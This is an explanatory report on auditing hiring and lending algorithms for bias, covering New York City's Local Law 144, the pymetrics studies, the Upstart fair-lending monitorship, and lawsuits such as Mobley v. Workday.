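The most common problem was that applicants had not given their race or sex. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them most applicants had left the information out. Meta and Airbnb estimate race when they don't know it, but the city does not let auditors do so. Auditors instead report how many applicants have missing information and calculate the ratios without them.

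Here is an invented example in which half of the applicants did not state their sex:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Did not state their sex | 500 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 | 0.68 |
| Everyone | 1,000 of 2,000 | 790 of 2,000 | 0.79 |

The published ratio would be 0.90, well above 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.79. The auditor can't calculate the second or third row because nobody knows which of the missing applicants are women.

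What an auditor can calculate is how far the true ratio might be from the published one. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are missing. If all the missing people belong to that group, its selection rate must be between these limits:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If the tool selected 450 of 1,000 women and only 200 people are missing, the selection rate for women could be from 37.5% to 54.2%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.75 and 1.08.

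Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. The audits therefore cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8 in a large share of cases, but this figure does not measure how many tools are biased.

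They also recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for people with missing data, which would take almost no extra work. In the example, the tool selected 47.5% of the applicants who stated their sex and 42% of those who didn't. A reader who saw that difference would have reason not to trust the 0.90.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone whether the employer has a valid audit. It received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

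In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of those two years that called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

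DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the bias auditors' independence and the data they had used. Although these were not proven violations, the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline judgments. DCWP had not followed its own procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. Violations could be more widespread than either review found, because both covered only companies that had published audits and would have missed any employer that never had one.

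In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising clearer complaint instructions and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the state had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave the department dependent on complaints, which very few people make.

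### What changed in 2026

The department's leadership and budget have changed since then. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's office pledged 180 more positions over three years. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. These changes give the department more capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but they don't show that it has used that capacity to enforce the law.

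The requirements themselves seem unchanged. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but does not change private employers' duties. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. It was still in committee when Hoodline reported on it.

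### The case for the law and the complaints about it

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it has done some good, most likely by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

The law has also let outsiders see results that companies normally keep private. Gerchick and colleagues needed those results to find that low ratios were common by race but absent by sex alone. The city and state reviewed 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so even imperfect publication helped outsiders check the government's work.

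Employers complain that they could not tell what the law covered. Ray, Sislak and Freedberg, of the employment law firm Littler, wrote in 2023 that the city had materially refined its interpretation at every stage. The city published its answers to common questions two business days before enforcement began. Other critics think the law covers too little. In its comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that the rules defined the tools too narrowly.

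Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. This would answer both complaints, because employers could no longer avoid the law by how they describe their use of a system, and they would know whether the law applied to them.

Even with a clearer definition, publishing a bad result would be risky, because a low impact ratio can help a rejected applicant sue and the law doesn't protect employers in return for publishing it. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine. The risk of federal enforcement has probably shrunk now that the EEOC plans to abandon the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, but private lawsuits remain possible.

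### Has hiring become fairer?

Neither evaluation measured whether employers hired more people from disadvantaged groups. Wright and colleagues argue that the law makes this impossible to know, because nobody can tell which employers use the tools and the city keeps no central collection of audits. Comparing audits over time doesn't solve the problem, because Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period, and most reports did not make clear whether the tool had changed.

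The audits also cover only the stage where the tool is used, often an early screening. A better study would compare the people hired before and after July 2023, at employers the law covers and at similar ones outside the city. Employers have that information but don't have to publish it. Researchers could instead test the whole selection process without the employers' help by sending matched applications from invented candidates, as Edelman and colleagues did with Airbnb hosts.

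Even if fewer employers used biased software, hiring might not become fairer, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who would decide instead.

### How other laws differ

Other governments rely less on published audits. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut drew on New York City's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but these rules require employers to give notice and do not require audits. Courts there may consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias, which gives employers some reason to test. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

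The European Union's AI Act places most of the responsibility on vendors. It classes hiring software as high-risk and requires the vendor to check its training data for bias, manage the risks and document the system before selling it. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the software and assign trained people to oversee it. Unlike New York City's law, the act requires vendors to deal with problems they find, but they can generally assess their own systems and do not have to publish impact ratios. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

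## How can a hiring tool pass its audit and still disadvantage some applicants?

An audit can clear a hiring tool that disadvantages some applicants if it combines results from many jobs, or if it tests the tool on people other than actual applicants. Both seem to have happened at pymetrics, a US vendor that tested every model for bias before release and paid outside researchers to examine its testing. A second team looked at real applications one job at a time and found a substantial disadvantage for Black applicants in about a tenth of the jobs it could test. An audit can also miss a disadvantage by looking only at who gets hired in the end, as happened with the records of a public employment agency in Barcelona.

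### Why Amazon couldn't edit the bias out

One obvious way to repair a biased hiring tool is to delete whatever reveals an applicant's sex or race, and Amazon tried this. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company realized that the ratings for technical jobs favored men. The programs marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

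Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but other words still carried information about sex. According to Fortune (2018), the system favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Each word is weak evidence of an applicant's sex, but a model can combine them. If five unrelated words each appear twice as often on men's résumés as on women's, all five appear together 2⁵ = 32 times as often. A developer can't delete every word that men use slightly more often, so deleting the few that look suspicious still leaves the model with information about sex.

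The programs' results were also close to random, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to NYSSCPA (2018), a US accountants' society, Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it is unclear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired.

### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for each job:

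1. The employer picks high-performing employees who already do the job, typically 50 to 100 of them, and they play the games.
2. The model learns to tell their play apart from that of other people in the company's database.
3. The company tries the model on a separate "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who gave their race and sex, with equal proportions from each group.
4. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company tries other combinations of game measurements. If no combination passes, it doesn't release a model.

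Comparing pass rates between groups is much sounder than deleting words, because a proxy that matters will affect the pass rates even if nobody knows what it is. Frida Polli, a founder of pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard" and that most common hiring practices failed it.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

In summer 2020, researchers at Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics's code did what the company claimed. They examined the programming records of seven client projects and the full data for one of them. They also fed the code deliberately skewed employee data, but could not get a biased model past the code's bias test. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

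Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before it saw any findings, and it could not block publication. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a review by the US think tank Brookings, judged the audit much more thorough than one commissioned by its rival HireVue, but noted that the auditors had not disclosed bias figures for the finished models.

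The audit covered only the test before release. The researchers had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not assess whether the games predicted job performance. They also warned that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. The company said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which partly reassured the researchers, but they had not audited that process.

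### What happened with real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset that the company provided later. The dataset covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because a typical position drew so many applications that staff could hardly read them all.

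Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. The company's own researchers had reached the same conclusion from pooled data. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) describes an earlier test, reported in a pymetrics patent, that also used data from several customers and found no significant racial difference in final scores.

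But the US guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply it to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did the same for positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
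| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. Without correction, the researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions. They used a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms to 5%. This reduced the count to 82 positions, about four of which could be false alarms.

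The 25.9% is a share of applications, many of which still earned a recommendation. The extra 11,513 recommendations would have gone to about 7% of all applications from Black applicants. The share of applications is also much larger than the share of positions, partly because chance is easier to rule out in a position with many applicants.

When applicants were grouped by sex alone, fewer than 2% of the positions tested showed adverse impact on women. The results were worse when applicants were grouped by both race and sex, which the 2020 audit had not done. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The combined comparison is stricter because it measures each group against the best-performing of more groups.

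Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers think they undercounted the people and positions affected. They probably did, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the applicants who answered differed from those who didn't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Even in the United States, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

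It is also unclear whether human recruiters would do better. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent invented applications to large US firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. They measured discrimination differently from the tests of the models, so the results can't be compared directly.

### How pooling hides a low ratio

Here is an invented example with two jobs:

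| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 490 of 700 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 135 of 300 (45%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 625 of 1,000 (62.5%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) | 0.99 |

The pooled ratio is almost perfect, even though neither job favors Black applicants and one clearly disadvantages them. Most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which accepts more people of every race, and this raised their overall acceptance rate. Pooling can also hide a disadvantage when a tool favors a group for one job and disfavors it for another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses this second case to explain the study.

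For the real models, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales jobs and 0.81 in computing and mathematical jobs. Both averages pass, but one in six of the computing positions tested showed adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately, and point out that New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to combine positions. But fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test outcomes for Black applicants separately. Auditors would do best to publish both the separate and the combined results, and say how many positions they couldn't test.

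### Why did the test before release miss it?

Pooling explains why the company's published analysis showed no apparent problem, but not how the models passed the test before release, since pymetrics tested each one separately.

The most likely reason is that the bias group differed from the real applicants, as the 2020 auditors had worried it might. Suppose a model passes 50% of white players and 42% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.84. If the white people who apply for a finance job play more like the current staff, 60% of them might pass. If the Black pass rate is still 42%, the ratio falls to 0.70.

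Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, suspects that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. In an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Bana gives the example of a balloon-popping game that measures appetite for risk. A person near the poverty line may see risk very differently from someone who has never gone hungry. Bana also notes that the models learn from each employer's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. Bana acknowledges that these are guesses, because the study has no evidence on causes.

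### Rejected again by the same vendor

When many employers buy from one vendor, an applicant rejected by one company can be rejected by others too. The vendor pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to two companies could get the same score at both.

Different models also often rejected the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3% (0.42⁴). When the researchers allowed for how selective each position was, they still found more people rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

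This doesn't show that the models were wrong about these people. Employers who judge independently will also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants, and the researchers had no measure of the applicants' ability. They argue that the pattern is distinctive to algorithms because employers' rejections in the study by Kline, Rose and Walters looked independent. But that study used invented applicants who were meant to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

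Applying to more positions lowers the risk of being rejected by all of them. At the researchers' request, the company ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. To bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, a person would need to apply to about 25 plausible positions, compared with 10 if the models were independent. In the real data, 84% of people applied to only one position.

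### Has the vendor repaired its models?

There seems to be no public evidence on whether pymetrics made any repairs. The data end four months after Harver bought the company in August 2022. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver did not respond when asked about the study. The data agreement let pymetrics have any repairs described in the study's paper, but the paper mentions none. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it debiased every algorithm and made "frequent checks" on real applicants. Those checks should have caught some of the 82 positions, but neither outside study examined the checks.

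The company deserves credit for sharing the data voluntarily and giving up any right to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

### Barcelona's equal totals

Hiring usually takes several steps, and small gaps can build up across them. If women's success rate is 90% of men's at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73, which fails it. A later stage can also cancel out an earlier gap, so the final totals look equal.

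Something like this may have happened at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. Its staff turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up a shortlist. The employer then decides whom to hire. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each matching a candidate to a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell leads Eticas, which carried out the audit. The European Union funded the work, but the paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from outside evaluators, which would bring business to firms like Eticas.

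Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
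| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The equal totals are also weak evidence in themselves, because the agency doesn't systematically collect what happens after it sends an employer a shortlist.

The audit couldn't determine whether the platform, the staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. TalentClue's matching method is secret, even from the agency. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of when they did so. The data contained nothing on skills or experience, and 24% of records did not give the candidate's sex. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

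Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The audit found no record of a retrained model or other deliberate repair. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved, from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates competed for each vacancy. The halving alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, and the cause of the rest of the fall is unknown. If the agency had introduced a bias remedy in 2018, a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with the whole improvement.

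## What have lawsuits, regulators and appointed monitors changed?

New York City lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit finds. US courts and regulators have gone further, making companies pay compensation, stop using scores or cameras, and test their models. But nobody seems to have published evidence that any of the cases below narrowed a gap between groups. The most informative case is the monitorship of the lender Upstart, where outside experts found a model that would have approved more Black applicants with slightly lower accuracy. Upstart rejected the experts' standard for adopting such models. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the legal theory behind most of these cases, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits.

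### What a disparate impact claim must show

In a disparate impact case, nobody has to prove that a company meant to discriminate. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the law firm that monitored Upstart, describes three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice, such as using a certain model, disproportionately harms a protected group.
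2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

The third step is especially important for algorithms, because a developer can build many different models from the same data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) cites research showing that equally accurate models can produce gaps of different sizes between groups, and adds that investigators have no efficient way to find the fairer ones.

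The law is also vague about how much worse an alternative may perform. Under official guidance on federal lending rules, the test is whether the business need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, while some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative. As of 2022, no agency or court had set a numerical limit.

### SafeRent and Rite Aid

SafeRent scores rental applicants for landlords. Renters in Massachusetts sued the company, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. According to Chien and colleagues, the complaint objected to the use of credit histories, which tend to be worse for these groups, and argued that the score failed to account for the rent that a voucher guarantees. If a voucher pays $1,500 of a $2,000 rent, an old credit card debt does little to predict whether the landlord will receive that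 $1,500.

In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.28 million and, for five years, not to give landlords scores for housing voucher holders unless outside experts have validated the scores. The agreement removes the disputed score, but landlords can still reject the same people for other reasons, and no published study appears to show whether more voucher holders found homes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid under consumer protection law, so it didn't have to prove disparate impact. Rite Aid's cameras compared shoppers with often blurry pictures of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. The FTC alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts, or about one every eight minutes. The alerts came from more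 than 130 stores across the country, so almost all must have been wrong.

The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and made it delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. The Detroit settlement let police keep the technology under tighter rules. A ban is easier to enforce, but Rite Aid had already switched the system off in 2020, before the order, and it closed its last stores in 2025. After that, the order could only help if other retailers took it as a warning.

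### What the Upstart monitor tested

Upstart runs an online platform whose model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor could make recommendations but could not force Upstart to follow them.

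Upstart changed its use of education data before any testing began. It had grouped colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores, and it switched to graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. If graduates of one such college earn 10% more than the average for this group of colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for colleges outside the group.

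The monitor then looked for proxies and found no variable that seemed to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The monitor could test only one variable at a time, so it could have missed combinations like those that kept Amazon from repairing its hiring tool.

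Its second test compared approval rates. The impact ratio for Black applicants is confidential, but it was below 0.90, the cut-off that the monitor used instead of the more lenient 0.8. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's standard for concern. The model had no obvious proxy for race but still approved Black applicants noticeably less often than white ones, so the monitor began to look for an alternative.

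### The fairer models it found

The monitor's software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings, and measured the accuracy and impact ratios of each resulting model. Upstart judges accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both defaults and early repayments. Relman Colfax focused on two candidates, which compare with Upstart's existing model as follows:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
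|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Accuracy in predicting defaults alone | About the same | Worse, especially for riskier applicants |

The monitor concluded that a court would probably accept Model 2 as a less discriminatory alternative, but the monitor would not have recommended Model 4. These results are simulated for people who applied in early 2021. The profit estimates also assume that the existing model's predictions were correct, although the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults. If so, some of the extra borrowers would have been more profitable than estimated in the table.

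Nobody used Model 2. Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method to search for alternatives to its current and future models.

### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate a fairer alternative model had to be. The monitor measured how much the existing model's error score varied across parts of the data. It estimated that the average score was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and proposed to accept any fairer model whose average fell within that range. Upstart instead compared the existing model and the alternative on the same parts of the data.

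Here is an invented example in which the methods give opposite answers:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 474 | 496 | 505 | 514 | 536 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The existing model's scores on the five parts of the data have a standard deviation of about 22, so their average is uncertain by about 10 points (22/√5). The alternative's average of 505 lies between 490 and 510, so it passes the monitor's test. But the alternative does worse than the existing model on every part, by an average of 5 points, and that difference is uncertain by less than half a point. Upstart's method would therefore reject the alternative.

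Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and hard cases. The monitor argued that a real difference can be too small to matter. In one experiment, it trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model scored 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's argument, but the monitor had used some later data to design the fairer model, which may have affected the result.

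One weakness of the monitor's range is that its width depends on the amount of testing, not on the consequences of an error. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of five would shrink the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely pass. Upstart also said it typically updates its model only for a gain of at least one point, so a loss of 4.8 points is hard to dismiss as meaningless.

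But Upstart's standard would make the search for alternatives nearly pointless. The existing model is built to do as well as possible on the error score, so a fairer model will usually do slightly worse, and a lender that accepts no loss will rarely adopt it. A better rule might be to accept as much loss of accuracy as the lender tolerates elsewhere, for example before rebuilding an ageing model. The monitor reports that some lenders already do this.

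### How the monitorship ended

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tests for gaps before every model update and looks for alternatives if any group's impact ratio is below 0.90. It also developed a search method it considers more effective, but to save money it planned to use this method on approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

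Upstart told the monitor that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The impact ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022, more than a year after the monitorship began, and the final report gives no later figure. Upstart had called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

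The monitorship changed Upstart's procedures, but there is no evidence that it changed who got loans. It also produced an unusually detailed public account of how to test a real lending model, which the monitor says other companies have used to improve their own testing.

### Earnest and the Apple Card

The lender Earnest faced a similar complaint about education data, but from a state that could enforce its demands. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest over its student loans. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and had not tested its models for disparate impact.

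The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, adopt written rules for using them and report to the attorney general. Upstart accepted similar duties voluntarily, but Earnest can't choose to drop them. No figures on approvals before and after the settlement seem to be public.

Investigations do not always confirm accusations of bias. In November 2019 a software developer complained online that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, even though they shared their finances. Other customers made similar complaints. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. According to Chien and colleagues, the bank that issued the card could explain its decision in every complaint the regulator had received, using factors such as credit scores, income and debt. Couples who share a bank account can still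 have very different credit histories. A statistical analysis of the lending policy also found no disparate impact on women.

Regression analyses of this kind usually compare applicants with similar finances. Upstart's monitor deliberately did not adjust for finances, because even a legitimate factor may have a less discriminatory substitute. The New York inquiry is good evidence against the original accusation, but it doesn't show that the card's model was the fairest one available.

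### Mobley v. Workday

The main issue in the most closely watched current case is whether a vendor is responsible when its customers reject people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its recruiting software. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff, which could cause the tools to repeat past bias. They also suggest the name of Mobley's historically Black college, Morehouse, could have acted as a proxy for race. Workday denies training its tools this way and says the tools assess qualifications.

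The court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let most of the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent applicants nationwide in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

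Workday asked the court in November to refuse that request and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

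This last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing with or without the AI. A better test would compare how often each group advanced at the same employers before and after those employers switched the feature on.

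The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. It has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and no ruling has required the company to change them.

### The evidence investigators rarely get

Chien and colleagues searched court and agency records up to May 2025 and examined 15 US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination. Their list is incomplete because many state and trial court records are hard to search. The simplest case involved a fixed age limit, which is easy to recognise as discrimination once discovered. iTutor's software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

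Most cases need much more evidence. Investigators have to show that a gap between groups is too large to be chance and large enough to matter, and that the algorithm caused it. To propose a less discriminatory alternative, they need enough data to build and test one. Companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because they kept poor records and sometimes on purpose. People may not know that an algorithm was used to assess them.

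Many companies also don't record race, and federal law generally stops lenders from considering it. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over allegedly discriminatory premiums, it couldn't identify the customers who might be owed compensation because it had no record of their race. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert in its case didn't analyze age because the data they had obtained didn't include it. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as the Meta settlement does, but this adds uncertainty to every later calculation.

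Mortgages are an exception, because US lenders must report data on applications, including applicants' race. Government researchers used this data to examine racial gaps in lending by credit unions, and applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union cited that research. Upstart, its monitor and the two advocacy groups all recommended similar reporting for other kinds of credit, which would let outsiders look for gaps without suing first.

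### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases and to eliminate their use of the theory wherever the law allowed. The EEOC, which enforces federal job discrimination law, then moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to exclude disparate impact claims from its fair lending rules. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department continued this policy in June 2026 with an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

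The government mainly argues that disparate impact law treats unequal results as near-proof of discrimination. In its view, this pushes companies to balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits, when the law should protect individuals from being treated differently because of race. Civil rights groups reply that a gap in results alone has never been enough to win a case, because a company can defend a practice it needs. They also argue that without disparate impact claims, companies could use neutral-looking rules to exclude people and not have to justify those rules.

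The government has a point that looking for a fairer model means paying attention to race. Upstart's monitor had to estimate applicants' race to compare models, even though the models did not use it. But if the law required proof of intent, many algorithms could not be challenged, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know that it disadvantages anyone. In the Workday case, the claims of intentional discrimination failed early, and only the disparate impact claims have let the plaintiffs seek evidence about how the tools work.

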